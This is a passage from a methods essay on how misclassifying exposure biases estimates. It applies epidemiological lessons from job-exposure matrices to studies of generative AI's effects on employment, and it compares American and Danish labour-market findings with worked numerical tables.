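The two groups' adoption rates are 70% and 39%, but the labels "exposed" and "unexposed" imply rates of 100% and 0%. This exaggerates the difference in exposure from 31 percentage points to 100, so the estimated difference in risk shrinks to 31% of its true size. A linear model that used the groups' adoption rates would avoid this underestimate.

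### How common exposure is decides which error matters more

Stewart and Correa-Villaseñor considered hazards to which fewer than 10% of people had been exposed at work. For such hazards, labelling unexposed people as exposed biases the odds ratio far more than missing exposed people does. By their formula, if 4% of people are exposed and the true odds ratio is 4, wrongly labelling 1% of unexposed people as exposed (a specificity of 99%) lowers the observed ratio to 3.4, while missing half of all exposed people lowers it only to 3.8. There are 24 unexposed people for every exposed one, so mislabelling even 1% of the unexposed noticeably dilutes the small exposed group. The exposed people whom the label misses hardly change the much larger unexposed group.

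As exposure becomes more common, the balance shifts. The next table applies the formula to a true odds ratio of 2:

| Share truly exposed | Label misses 30% of the exposed | Label wrongly includes 30% of the unexposed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.97 | 1.15 |
| 20% | 1.87 | 1.45 |
| 45% | 1.67 | 1.73 |
| 80% | 1.29 | 1.93 |

*Information bias*, a chapter on measurement error from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), concludes that builders of job-exposure matrices should favour specificity when the matrix is for the general population and exposure is rare, and sensitivity when it is for an industry in which exposure is common.

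Generative AI use has gone from rare towards common within a few years, and it differs between countries. In a country near the bottom of Henseke's European range, 3% of workers use AI, including 8% of those in the top fifth of occupations. Labelling that fifth "exposed" gives a sensitivity of 0.53, which is better than in the American example, and a specificity of 0.81. Yet a doubling of the odds among users would appear as an odds ratio of 1.06, because 92% of the "exposed" workers don't use AI. If adoption grew from this level to that of the American example, a study following the same occupations would see the gap between its groups widen from 6% to 23%, even if the effect on each user never changed.

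### Moving the cut-off

Researchers choose the cut-off between exposed and unexposed occupations, but a better choice would not solve the problem. A lower cut-off classifies more users as exposed, but also more non-users. Suppose adoption in each fifth of the workforce, from the highest-scoring occupations to the lowest, is 70%, 55%, 45%, 35% and 20%, which averages 45%.

| Comparison | Sensitivity | Specificity | A true odds ratio of 2 appears as |
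|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth with the rest | 0.31 | 0.89 | 1.23 |
| Top two fifths with the rest | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.22 |
| Top three fifths with the rest | 0.76 | 0.53 | 1.23 |
| Top four fifths with the rest | 0.91 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| Top fifth with bottom fifth only | 0.78 | 0.73 | 1.42 |

In this example the choice of cut-off hardly matters, since each gain in sensitivity lowers specificity by about as much. Leaving out occupations with middling exposure, as Massenkoff and McCrory do, helps more. But it also shrinks the sample and makes the two groups less comparable, because software developers and roofers differ in many ways besides their use of AI.

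### A Finnish matrix for stress at work

These AI figures rest on an assumed adoption rate, but epidemiologists have estimated the sensitivity and specificity of real matrices. Solovieva, Pensola and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the Validity of Job Exposure Matrix for Psychosocial Factors*, estimated both for psychological demands, control over one's work, monotony, social support and job strain (high demands combined with low control). These exposures resemble AI use more than silica dust does, because people with the same job title can differ widely in them.

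The matrix is based on interviews with 4,619 Finnish workers in a health survey of 2000–01. An occupation needed at least ten respondents to get its own value, and the team merged smaller ones with similar occupations, which left 110 groups for men and 101 for women. For every exposure except job strain, the team took the median answer in each occupation and labelled it high or low by comparing it with the median for all men or all women. They tested the matrix on 11,326 people interviewed in five other national surveys between 1997 and 2009.

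Nobody can measure job strain with an instrument, so the team had no perfect standard against which to count mistakes. They used a Bayesian method, which combines starting assumptions with data to give a range of plausible values. For the first survey they assumed that workers' own answers were almost perfect and that nothing was known about the matrix's accuracy. The resulting estimates then became the starting assumptions for the later surveys. The table gives the estimates from those surveys, and the odds ratio that each would produce if the true one were 3:

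| Exposure | Men: sensitivity, specificity | Men: 3.0 appears as | Women: sensitivity, specificity | Women: 3.0 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High demands | 0.41, 0.76 | 1.21 | 0.49, 0.75 | 1.28 |
| Low control | 0.67, 0.70 | 1.45 | 0.76, 0.68 | 1.58 |
| High job strain | 0.60, 0.82 | 1.60 | 0.78, 0.86 | 1.99 |
| Low social support | 0.60, 0.62 | 1.25 | 0.44, 0.71 | 1.17 |
| Monotonous work | 0.36, 0.90 | 1.50 | 0.46, 0.86 | 1.52 |

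The predictions assume that half of workers are truly exposed to each of high demands, low control and low support, a third to monotonous work and a quarter to high strain. Even in the best column, half of the excess odds are lost. Weak effects would usually go undetected. With 5,000 men and 5,000 women, a true odds ratio of 1.5 would be statistically significant only among women, and only for low control and high strain.

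The accuracy estimates were almost identical in the two sets of surveys, which Solovieva and colleagues took as a sign that they were robust. But some agreement was to be expected, since the second set of estimates started from the first. The method also depends heavily on workers' answers, and the first survey supplied both the matrix and the answers used to judge it. For AI, the assumption that people report their exposure almost perfectly would be easier to defend, except where AI is hidden inside other software.

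Researchers often summarize a label's accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a useless label and 1 for a perfect one. The top-fifth AI label in the example scores 0.20, close to the Finnish matrix's weakest columns, such as high demands among men (0.17), and far below job strain among women (0.64).

The table also shows how a matrix can create false differences between groups of people. The same true effect of job strain would look considerably stronger in women than in men only because the matrix classifies women better. This can also happen in studies of AI that compare young workers with older ones. Suppose 80% of young workers in the top fifth of occupations by exposure use AI, compared with 40% of other young workers, and the rates for older workers are 55% and 35%. A true doubling of the odds in both groups would appear as an odds ratio of 1.29 among young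 workers and 1.15 among older ones.

The matrix's result was consistent with the predicted dilution for men but not for women. Men who reported high strain had 3.07 times the odds of depressive symptoms of men with low strain. By the formula, the matrix should reduce this odds ratio to about 1.6, and it gave 1.34 (95% interval 1.04 to 1.72). Among women, the self-reported odds ratio was 2.38, which should shrink to about 1.7. The matrix gave 1.09, with an upper limit of 1.37, so ordinary dilution can't explain the whole gap. Solovieva and colleagues suspect that reporting bias inflated the self-reported association, as it may have done among the French healthcare workers.

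### Does random mislabelling only weaken effects?

In every calculation so far, mislabelling has pulled the odds ratio towards 1. Researchers often treat this as a rule and argue that the true effect must be larger than the one found with a crude exposure measure. Blair (2007) defended a version of this rule, complaining that papers often suggest misclassification explains a positive finding, when non-differential error usually hides effects instead of creating them. Others are less willing to assume this. *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust* (Gamble, Nicolich and Boffetta, 2012), a review that included a study based on a job-exposure matrix, lists misclassified exposure among the possible explanations for a weak positive association.

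According to *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* (Jurek, Greenland and colleagues, 2005), the rule holds when exposure has two levels, the error rates are exactly the same whatever the outcome, errors in exposure are independent of errors in other variables, and other biases don't interact with the exposure errors. Even then, the rule describes the average of many repeated studies, not the result of any one.

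A study of silica and lupus shows how badly relying on the rule can mislead researchers. Cooper, Powers and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, report that detailed job histories gave a relative risk of 2.9, whereas standard industry and occupation codes gave 0.4, which would imply that silica protects against lupus. Simple dilution could have reduced 2.9 to near 1, but not well below 1 unless the codes were worse than random guessing at identifying exposed workers. Some other error, or chance, must have contributed.

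### More than two groups

When a study sorts people into three or more exposure groups, random mislabelling can exaggerate the effect in the middle groups. *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect* (Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin, 1990) gives numerical examples of this, and of cases where the whole trend reverses.

Suppose only heavy users of AI have a higher risk of losing their job. An index mislabels 30% of heavy users as light users and 20% of light users as heavy users, and these error rates are the same for people who later lose their job and people who don't.

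| AI use | Workers | True risk | True risk ratio | Observed risk | Observed risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 4% | 1.0 | 4% | 1.0 |
| Light | 300 | 4% | 1.0 | 5.6% | 1.4 |
| Heavy | 200 | 12% | 3.0 | 9.6% | 2.4 |

The index dilutes the effect among heavy users, as the rule predicts, but it also makes light use appear to have an effect when it has none. If its only error were instead to label 30% of heavy users as non-users, the risk among those labelled non-users would rise to 4.9% and light use would seem to protect jobs, with a risk ratio of 0.82.

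When a study sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, researchers often treat a steady rise in the outcome from the lowest fifth to the highest as evidence that AI is the cause. The example shows that mislabelling can produce such a rise from an effect confined to the top. Mislabelling can also flatten a real rise. IARC cites a pooled study in which the odds ratios for lung cancer across four rising categories of silica exposure were 1.15, 1.33, 1.29 and 1.45, nearly flat in the middle, while an analysis of exposure as a continuous quantity showed a steady increase. IARC attributes the difference to misclassification, although categories are also less precise.

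Misclassification is less likely to reverse a trend than to distort its shape. *When will nondifferential misclassification of an exposure preserve the direction* (1994), a reply to Dosemeci and colleagues, shows that random errors cannot reverse a trend if the true effect always runs one way and people with higher true exposure receive higher measured values on average. Indices such as Felten's probably come close to meeting the second condition, since adoption tends to rise with their scores. The 2018 machine-learning index has a correlation of 0.08 with adoption, which is too weak to support the same conclusion.

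### Cutting a continuous score

Splitting a score at a cut-off can produce labels whose errors are related to the outcome, even when the errors in the score are not. Jurek and colleagues cite a 1991 paper by Flegal, Keyl and Nieto on this effect, and van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, cover it in their list of common misunderstandings about measurement error. It happens because people near the cut-off are the most likely to be mislabeled, and their risk differs from that of others with the same true label.

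Suppose 4,000 workers use AI for one, three, five or seven hours a week, with 1,000 at each level, and each hour adds two percentage points to the risk of job loss. A study classifies anyone above four hours as exposed. It overestimates weekly use by two hours for a fifth of workers and underestimates it by two hours for another fifth, regardless of whether they lose their jobs.

| | Lost their job | Kept their job |
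|---|---|---|
| Truly exposed workers | 240 | 1,760 |
| Share labelled correctly (sensitivity) | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Truly unexposed workers | 80 | 1,920 |
| Share labelled correctly (specificity) | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Most of the unexposed workers who lost their jobs used AI for three hours, close to the cut-off, so the study mislabels more of them. The true risks are 12% and 4%, a ratio of 3.0, but the study's estimates are 11.6% and 4.4%, a ratio of 2.6. A formula based on an overall sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 would have predicted a ratio of 2.3. A researcher who used that formula to correct the study's estimate would get 3.6, which is too high.

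Designs based on the top fifth of occupations may be especially prone to differential error, meaning error that varies with the outcome. *A Simulation Study of Categorizing Continuous Exposure Variables Measured with Error*, which concerns autism research, found noticeable differential error when the cut-off lay at the extremes of the observed values. With such error, there is no general guarantee that the estimate is too small. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* gives examples in which approximately equal error rates did not ensure bias towards no effect.

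### Linked errors in exposure and outcome

Sometimes the same mistake affects the measures of both exposure and outcome. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 workers whether they use AI and whether their job has become less secure. 400 of them actually use AI, and jobs have become less secure for 10% of users and 10% of non-users. However, one in ten respondents in every group rushes and answers yes to both questions.

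| | Workers | Less secure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users, truth | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Non-users, truth | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| AI users, as recorded | 460 | 136 | 30% |
| Non-users, as recorded | 540 | 54 | 10% |

AI use now seems to triple insecurity, though it has no effect. Each error is non-differential by itself, because neither depends on the other variable's true value. The false association arises because the same people make both errors.

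An occupation score avoids this problem in most studies, but not when the outcome is leaving an occupation. If a coder records a roofer as a payroll clerk one year and corrects the mistake the next, the roofer appears to have quit an exposed occupation, so the same error determines both his exposure and his outcome. If the Danish registers miscode office jobs in some years but not others, exposed office occupations will appear to lose more workers than they do.

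### When the error is in a group's rate

A researcher might avoid labels by comparing occupations' rates of job loss with their rates of AI adoption. Random mistakes by survey respondents then make the estimate too large, just as wrong occupation codes in the survey do. *Effects of Nondifferential Exposure Misclassification in Ecologic Studies* showed this for studies that compare whole groups. Suppose 80% of workers in one occupation and 20% in another use AI, and the rate of job loss is three percentage points higher in the first. Each additional 10 points of adoption then goes with 0.5 points more job loss. If a fifth of users don't realise that their software contains AI, the survey records 64% and 16%, and the estimate rises to 0.63 points.

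*Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains that mislabelling individuals changes a group's average exposure but not its average risk. Two economists studying the same occupations could therefore err in opposite directions, one underestimating AI's effect by labelling the top fifth as exposed and the other overestimating it by using survey rates.

### One study and chance

Jurek and colleagues tested how often a single study exceeds the truth even when all the conditions of the rule hold. They simulated studies of 10,000 people, 10,000 times for each combination of settings. These results are for a true risk ratio of 1.5:

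| Share exposed | Sensitivity, specificity | Risk among the unexposed | Average estimate | Studies above 1.5 | Studies below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8, 0.8 | 1% | 1.28 | 19% | 9% |
| 50% | 0.8, 0.8 | 10% | 1.27 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.8, 1.0 | 1% | 1.43 | 47% | 13% |
| 10% | 0.8, 0.8 | 1% | 1.13 | 9% | 28% |

Overestimates were common when the outcome was rare and the mislabelling mild, and almost never occurred when chance played a small part. *Things Don't Always Go as Expected* (Whitcomb and Naimi, 2020) shows that a small chance difference can be enough to produce one. In its hypothetical cohort, exposure doubles the risk, and the test detects 90% of exposed people on average. By chance, it detects 92% of the exposed people who fall ill and 87% of those who stay well, so the estimated risk ratio is 2.04 instead of 2.

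When mislabelling is severe, a study is less likely to overestimate the effect by chance. In the AI example, the average estimate is 1.23 and the true value is 2. With a standard error of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, fewer than one study in 100 would produce an estimate above 2. About one in six would produce an estimate below 1, which would suggest that AI protects jobs.

Even in payroll data on a million people, the most exposed fifth of the workforce may consist of only a few dozen occupations. A bad year for one large occupation, for reasons unrelated to AI, can therefore move the whole group's average.

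Publication can add to the problem. Van Smeden and colleagues point out that when error makes estimates imprecise, the statistically significant ones tend to be too large. With a standard error of 0.2, an AI study would need an estimate of about 1.48 to reach significance. If only significant results were published, every positive one would overstate the 1.23 that the design gives on average, though most would still understate the true 2.

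## Is a worker's own use of AI the right standard of exposure?

Asbestos harms people through the fibres they breathe, so an epidemiologist can define a worker's exposure as her own dose and judge a matrix by how closely it estimates that dose. A worker's own use of AI is not an equivalent measure, because other people's use can also affect her. A payroll clerk can lose her job because her employer bought software that she never touched, because a colleague with a chatbot now does the work of two people, or because her employer's clients have started running their own payroll with AI. A survey that correctly recorded her as a non-user would miss the AI use that led to her job loss.

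### Own use, the employer's use and the market

A worker's own use of AI is the natural measure of exposure for effects on her speed, skills and pay, but it leaves out people whose work changes because others use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations. Among those who did not use chatbots at work, 4% reported that chatbots had created new work for them. The share was 10% among teachers, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to their students' use.

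An employer's use of AI is closer to decisions about hiring and layoffs than a worker's own use is, but a yes-or-no measure does little to distinguish firms once most of them use AI. It counts a firm where two people have tried a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its payroll department around AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, although the executives averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week, and firms reported little impact.

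A worker's exposure also depends on whether her customers use AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) tracks thousands of companies' spending on online freelancers and on AI providers from 2021 to 2025, and finds that companies replaced freelancers with AI. A freelance copywriter can lose clients this way even if she doesn't use AI herself.

Exposure is hardest to assign to people who were never hired. A graduate who never found a job as a payroll clerk doesn't use AI at work and has no employer whose AI use a survey could record. She is affected by the AI that all her potential employers use or expect to use. An occupation's score can stand for this market-wide exposure, but it can't show how AI affected her.

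| Measure | Suited to | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's own use | Speed, skills and pay of users | Jobs lost to other people's use, and people never hired |
| Employer's use | That employer's hiring and layoffs | Use by customers and competitors, and cuts made in anticipation of AI |
| Occupation's exposure | The combined effect on a whole occupation | How the effect arises, and which workers it reaches |

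### Ecologic and semi-individual studies

Epidemiologists who study air pollution also have to combine data on individuals with data on groups. *Does Particulate Air Pollution Contribute to Infant Death?* calls a study ecologic if it measures both pollution and health by area, and semi-individual if it measures health for each person but pollution only by area. Künzli and Tager (1997) introduced the term "semi-individual" in *The semi-individual study in air pollution epidemiology* because others often called these studies ecological, even though the studies record outcomes and many other facts for each person. They defended the design as valid by comparison with truly ecologic studies.

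The main danger of group data is the ecological fallacy, which means inferring a relationship among individuals from one among groups when the two differ. *Assessing Health Consequences of Vitamin D Fortification Utilizing a Societal Experiment Design* warns that studies with individual outcomes but group exposure also run this risk. It discusses studies that compared people born when margarine contained added vitamin D with people born when it did not. The margarine supplied only about 13% of the vitamin D in the diet, and nobody had measured what each person consumed.

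These positions are compatible. A researcher who knows each person's age and schooling can adjust for differences between groups, but cannot tell from that information whether the people who fell ill were the ones with unusual exposure.

A study that links occupation scores to each worker's pay is semi-individual by this definition. A study that relates an occupation's employment growth to its score is ecologic, even if the researchers counted the jobs from individual payroll records. This is not necessarily a flaw, because the number of jobs describes a market, not a person. But it would be an ecologic fallacy to conclude from such a study that AI users are the ones who lose out.

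### One slope for the occupation and another for the worker

If researchers know both each worker's use of AI and the average for her occupation, they can estimate a slope for each:

*Y* = *α* + *β*₁*Z* + *β*₂(*X* − *Z*) + *e*

Here *X* is the worker's own use of AI, *Z* is the occupation's average, and *X* − *Z* is the worker's departure from that average. In this between-and-within model, the slope *β*₁ compares occupations and *β*₂ compares workers in the same occupation. The two slopes are equal if AI affects only the people who use it and nothing else interferes. If an occupation's adoption also affects everybody in it by an amount *γ*, then *β*₁ = *β*₂ + *γ*, so the gap between the slopes measures the effect of other people's use.

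Suppose employers need fewer people as AI spreads through an occupation, but prefer to keep those who can use it. Suppose also that each 10-percentage-point rise in adoption increases every worker's risk of losing their job by two percentage points, and that using AI lowers a worker's own risk by four percentage points.

| Occupation | Share using AI | Job loss among users | Job loss among non-users | Job loss overall |
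|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 20% | 6% | 10% | 9.2% |
| Payroll clerks | 80% | 18% | 22% | 18.8% |

A study of colleagues would find that AI users' risk of losing their jobs is four percentage points lower than non-users'. A comparison of the occupations would find that the risk is 9.6 points higher where adoption is 60 points higher, which is equivalent to a 16-point increase from no use to full use. Both results are correct, but concluding from the second that AI users are more likely than their colleagues to lose their jobs would be an ecological fallacy.

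A regression on each worker's own use alone would mix differences between colleagues with differences between occupations. If the occupations are equally large, 15.6% of all users and 12.4% of all non-users lose their jobs, and this gap of 3.2 points matches neither the gap between colleagues nor the gap between occupations. Better data on individuals therefore can't separate the two unless the model also includes the occupation's average use.

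*Design and analysis of multilevel analytic studies* (1994) notes that comparisons between individuals avoid confounding between groups, while comparisons between groups suffer less from attenuation, and it proposes combining the two in research on air pollution.

Reporting errors can also make the two slopes differ when other people's use has no effect. Suppose using AI raises the risk of job loss by 10 percentage points, and one in ten workers gives the wrong answer about whether they use it. With the American adoption figures, the comparison within occupations gives 7.4 points. The comparison between occupations gives 12.5, because the wrong answers make the occupations' adoption rates look more alike than they are. A researcher might then mistake the five-point difference for a market effect.

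The model can be extended to employers by splitting each worker's exposure into the occupation's average, the difference between her employer's average and the occupation's, and the difference between her own exposure and her employer's average. No major study of AI has estimated the slopes on all three parts together, but several have estimated one or two of them.

### Young workers in American payroll data

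The best-known comparison of occupations is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), whose August 2026 revision has data through June 2026. The paper uses ADP payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms present in the data since January 2021. It sorts occupations into fifths by beta and tracks employment by age.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. Separations did not rise, so the gap came from reduced hiring. The people most affected are therefore largely those who were not hired, and nobody could have recorded their own use of AI in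 those jobs.

The researchers call their results descriptive and give several reasons for caution. Employment in the most exposed occupations had risen during the pandemic and was already falling before ChatGPT appeared. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, rose by about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020 and then fell by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, so AI or other causes account for the remaining 17. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the gap between the top and bottom fifths from 18 points to 9. That adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, because AI may replace the kind of knowledge that formal education provides.

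The gap is also much smaller in census data. From 2022 to 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13.2 points in the ADP data but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, where the confidence interval includes zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services (23.1 and 21.3 points) but disagree for education, health and public administration, where the census figures show exposed occupations growing faster. Revisions to the census weights may explain some of this.

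Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not test whether the decline was larger at firms that use AI, because the firms in ADP's data are anonymous. They instead grouped states by Claude use relative to the size of the labour force. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the highest use and fell least in the states with the lowest. This is consistent with AI affecting whole markets, but states with high use may differ in other ways, such as how much they depend on technology firms.

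### Users and non-users in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard linked survey answers from about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, collected in late 2024, to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation. They then compared how outcomes changed after November 2022 for AI users and non-users in the same occupation.

Workers who used chatbots with their employers' encouragement earned about 9% more than non-users without encouragement, and users without encouragement earned 4% more than those same non-users. These gaps already appear in records from before chatbots arrived. After November 2022, the earnings and hours of users and non-users followed similar trends, and the estimates rule out average effects above 2%. Even people who used chatbots every day, or who said they saved more than an hour a day, had no detectable change in pay.

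In workplaces that encourage chatbots, about 43% of the total, total hours also changed no differently than elsewhere, and the estimates again rule out effects above 2%. Total hours could hide a shift away from young workers, so the researchers also looked at the early-career share of employment. That share had fallen by about 0.6 points in exposed occupations, from a base of about 8%. It fell no faster in encouraging workplaces, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a point. Even if every encouraging workplace had reached that limit, encouragement would account for 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points, of the 0.6-point decline.

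The comparison is weaker than it seems, because many people use chatbots without their employer's encouragement. Where employers take no initiative, 41% of workers have used one at work, compared with 76% where the employer encourages use but does nothing else. If AI changes a workplace's demand for labour only through its workers' use, this 35-point gap captures only about a third of the effect of moving from no use to full use. An upper limit of 2% on the difference between workplaces therefore allows a full effect of up to about 6%.

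A larger gap in the evidence comes from comparing only people in the same occupation. The comparison misses any effect that AI has on all payroll clerks, whether or not they or their employers use it. Humlum and Vestergaard call this the "missing intercept" and give three reasons to think it is small. The 11 occupations kept a stable 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark. Among non-adopters, 99.5% said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. In a model of the labour market, adopters affect other workers only if the adopters' own pay or employment changes, and neither had changed.

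These reasons are fairly strong for pay and weaker for the hiring of young people. The share of total hours can stay stable even if there are fewer jobs for beginners. The survey covered only people who already worked in one of the occupations. The model does not cover firms that stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, and the researchers list such freezes as a possible cause of the decline in early-career jobs.

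### Occupation as an instrument

The Danish pay gaps show why researchers distrust simple comparisons between people who chose to use AI and people who didn't. Economists often deal with this problem by finding an instrument, something that changes people's exposure but has no other connection with the outcome. They predict exposure from the instrument, then relate the outcome to the prediction. If the instrument is a worker's occupation, the prediction is the occupation's adoption rate, so this gives the same slope as group-based assignment.

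For example, suppose using AI adds $1 to hourly pay, and ambitious people earn $3 an hour more than others whether they use it or not. Half the workers in each of two occupations are ambitious. In the first, 20 out of 100 workers use AI, and 16 of those are ambitious. Users there earn $2.13 more than non-users, more than twice the true effect. In the second occupation, 60 out of 100 workers use AI. Average pay is 40 cents higher than in the first, and dividing that by the 40-percentage-point difference in AI use gives the correct $1. Ambition does not bias this comparison because both occupations have the same share of ambitious people.

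This depends on occupations being alike in everything except AI. If 60% of workers in the second occupation were ambitious, the estimate would be $1.75. The extra ambition adds only 30 cents to average pay, but the calculation divides the whole difference in average pay by 0.4, including those 30 cents. The less occupations differ in adoption, the more a difference in something like ambition distorts the estimate.

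Group exposure works best as an instrument when people have little control over their group's exposure and exposure varies little within groups. *Design Issues in Small-Area Studies of Environment and Health* (Elliott and Savitz, 2008) gives the example of by-products from disinfecting drinking water, whose levels vary much more between areas than within them. Residents don't decide how the water company treats the supply. By contrast, more than four fifths of the variation in AI use lies within occupations, and people choose occupations based partly on traits that also affect their pay.

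Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, used this approach for the United States, surveying about 25,000 workers between December 2024 and March 2026. They used beta to predict each occupation's adoption rather than relating job postings directly to the adoption rates that workers reported, because firms in trouble may push their staff to use AI, which would make adoption look harmful even if it were not. An extra 0.1 of beta went with 3.4 points more adoption and, after ChatGPT's release, 0.9% fewer job postings. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a 2.7% fall in postings for every 10 points of adoption, with a standard error of the same size.

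The result was therefore not statistically significant, and neither was the effect on job loss. Hartley and colleagues could rule out falls in postings of more than about 8% for every 10 points. An increase in job loss of 0.37 percentage points remains possible, which sounds small but would be about a third of the monthly rate at which workers become unemployed (about 1.1%).

Predicting adoption from beta solves only part of the problem, because the predicted rate is beta on another scale and is still correlated with everything else that distinguishes high-scoring occupations. If postings in those occupations had fallen by 0.9% per 0.1 of beta for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the end of pandemic hiring, the estimate would still be 2.7%.

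Hartley and colleagues also tried Massenkoff and McCrory's usage-based score in place of beta. Postings then fell by 11% for every 10 points of predicted adoption, a statistically significant result. Random error in beta can't account for the difference, because it would weaken beta's links with postings and adoption in the same proportion, and the estimate divides one by the other. Hartley and colleagues suspect that AI use rises where firms are already cutting back, so they prefer the result with beta. But the usage-based score may better identify work that AI is already replacing, which would be a reason to prefer it instead. These data can't show which explanation is right.

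Occupation is also an invalid instrument for a worker's own AI use when other people's use affects her outcome. In the example of bank tellers and payroll clerks, it would lead us to estimate that a worker's own use raises her risk of job loss by 16 points, when it lowers that risk by four. The 16 points are still a correct estimate of the effect of a whole occupation adopting AI, provided that nothing else differs between the occupations.

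Workers can also change occupation because of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely to have switched occupations since November 2022, and that those who switched moved to better-paid, more exposed occupations. A study that assigned scores by workers' latest occupation would count some unusually successful people in those occupations. Using the occupation each person had before ChatGPT's release avoids this problem.

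### Exposure inside each firm

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) builds a matrix with a separate cell for each occupation in each firm and year from 2010 to 2023. It searches online résumés for employees who develop AI applications, uses an LLM to extract what the applications do, and measures how closely each one matches the tasks that O\*NET lists for the firm's occupations. Payroll clerks at a firm that built a tool for checking timesheets therefore score higher than those at firms that built no such tool. The method misses firms that buy AI from outside, and the period mostly predates generative AI.

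Firms don't adopt AI at random, so the team also used an instrument. Companies tend to recruit from the same universities each year, so when a university starts to produce more AI graduates, its usual employers can hire them more easily. Those employers then adopt more AI for a reason that has little to do with their own prospects. The instrument would fail if the same universities also began to supply those employers with better graduates in other fields.

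Within a firm, a one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's average exposure lowered its share of the firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. The loss was smaller if the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could spend more time on the others. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raised the share by about 7.5%. Beta does not measure how concentrated the exposure is.

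Firms that adopted AI also grew faster and hired more people, and Hampole and colleagues found only a modest overall effect on employment in exposed occupations. Food preparation workers had almost no exposure but still lost employment share, because their employers seldom adopted AI and grew more slowly. AI can therefore affect even occupations with scores near zero, which most studies use as their comparison group.

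### How far measurement explains the different findings

| Study | Measure of exposure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Occupation's score | Young workers in more and less exposed US occupations, to June 2026 | Employment 19% lower in exposed occupations |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Own use, and employer's encouragement | Danish workers and workplaces within occupations, to December 2024 | No effect above 2% on pay or hours |
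| Hartley and colleagues | Adoption predicted from the score | US occupations, all ages, to 2025 | No significant change in postings or job loss |
| Hampole and colleagues | Match between a firm's AI and its workers' tasks | Occupations within and between US firms, 2010–2023 | Large losses within firms, small effect overall |

The studies disagree somewhat less than they appear to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a 19% shortfall among them would lower total employment by less than 2%. Both the Danish estimates of total hours and the American estimates for all ages could miss an effect of that size. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves find no widespread job loss.

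The Danish result for early-career workers is harder to reconcile with the American one. Its limit of a third of a percentage point, on a base of 8%, means that workplaces that encouraged AI use reduced their share of young workers by at most about 4% relative to other workplaces. If the American shortfall arose mainly in firms that had adopted AI, and Denmark had a shortfall of similar size, the Danish study should have found it. If the shortfall came from market-wide changes, including firms that cut hiring before adopting AI, the Danish design would miss it. The conflict could therefore come from the level at which the studies measure exposure, or from a cause other than AI that affects exposed occupations everywhere.

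Comparing exposed occupations with others can also make AI's effect on an age group look larger than the group's total job loss. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed occupations and 1,000 in others. AI removes 100 jobs from the exposed occupations, and all 100 people find work in the others. Exposed occupations now employ 900 young people and the others 1,100, a shortfall of 18%, although just as many young people have jobs as before. Something like this may have happened in the ADP data, where total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, while employment in every older group grew. In that case the shortfall would measure a shift between occupations, which still matters to a graduate who wanted to be an accountant.

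The exposure measure cannot explain why the ADP and census results differ, because both comparisons use the same scores and years. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that young people may have moved to employers outside it. If they did, the effect on the sampled firms would be larger than the effect on the labour market as a whole.

Study design matters less than one might expect when studies use the same exposure measure. *Across the Atlantic* (Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues) used résumé data to compare occupation groups within large firms in the United States and the European Union, controlling for shocks that hit a whole firm. Early-career employment fell more in exposed groups in both places, and by similar amounts. Comparisons based on adoption have again found less evidence of an effect on employment. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin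 and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that employment had changed differently in industries that use more AI, although productivity had grown faster there.

Timing probably accounts for some of the remaining differences. The Danish records end two years after ChatGPT's release, whereas Hampole and colleagues measured changes over five years. The American shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% by June 2026. The Danish workers also mostly used general-purpose chatbots, while the firms in the résumé data hired people to build AI for particular tasks, which may replace labour more directly.

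## How much does the result depend on who or what fills in the matrix?

The American comparison of young workers in more and less exposed occupations relies on scores that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, gave to tasks in 2023. Another model would have given different scores. Indices built from chat logs rely less on such judgements, but they depend on who uses the product the logs come from. In both cases, researchers can repeat a study with a matrix from a different source to see whether the result changes.

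### One rubric, three models

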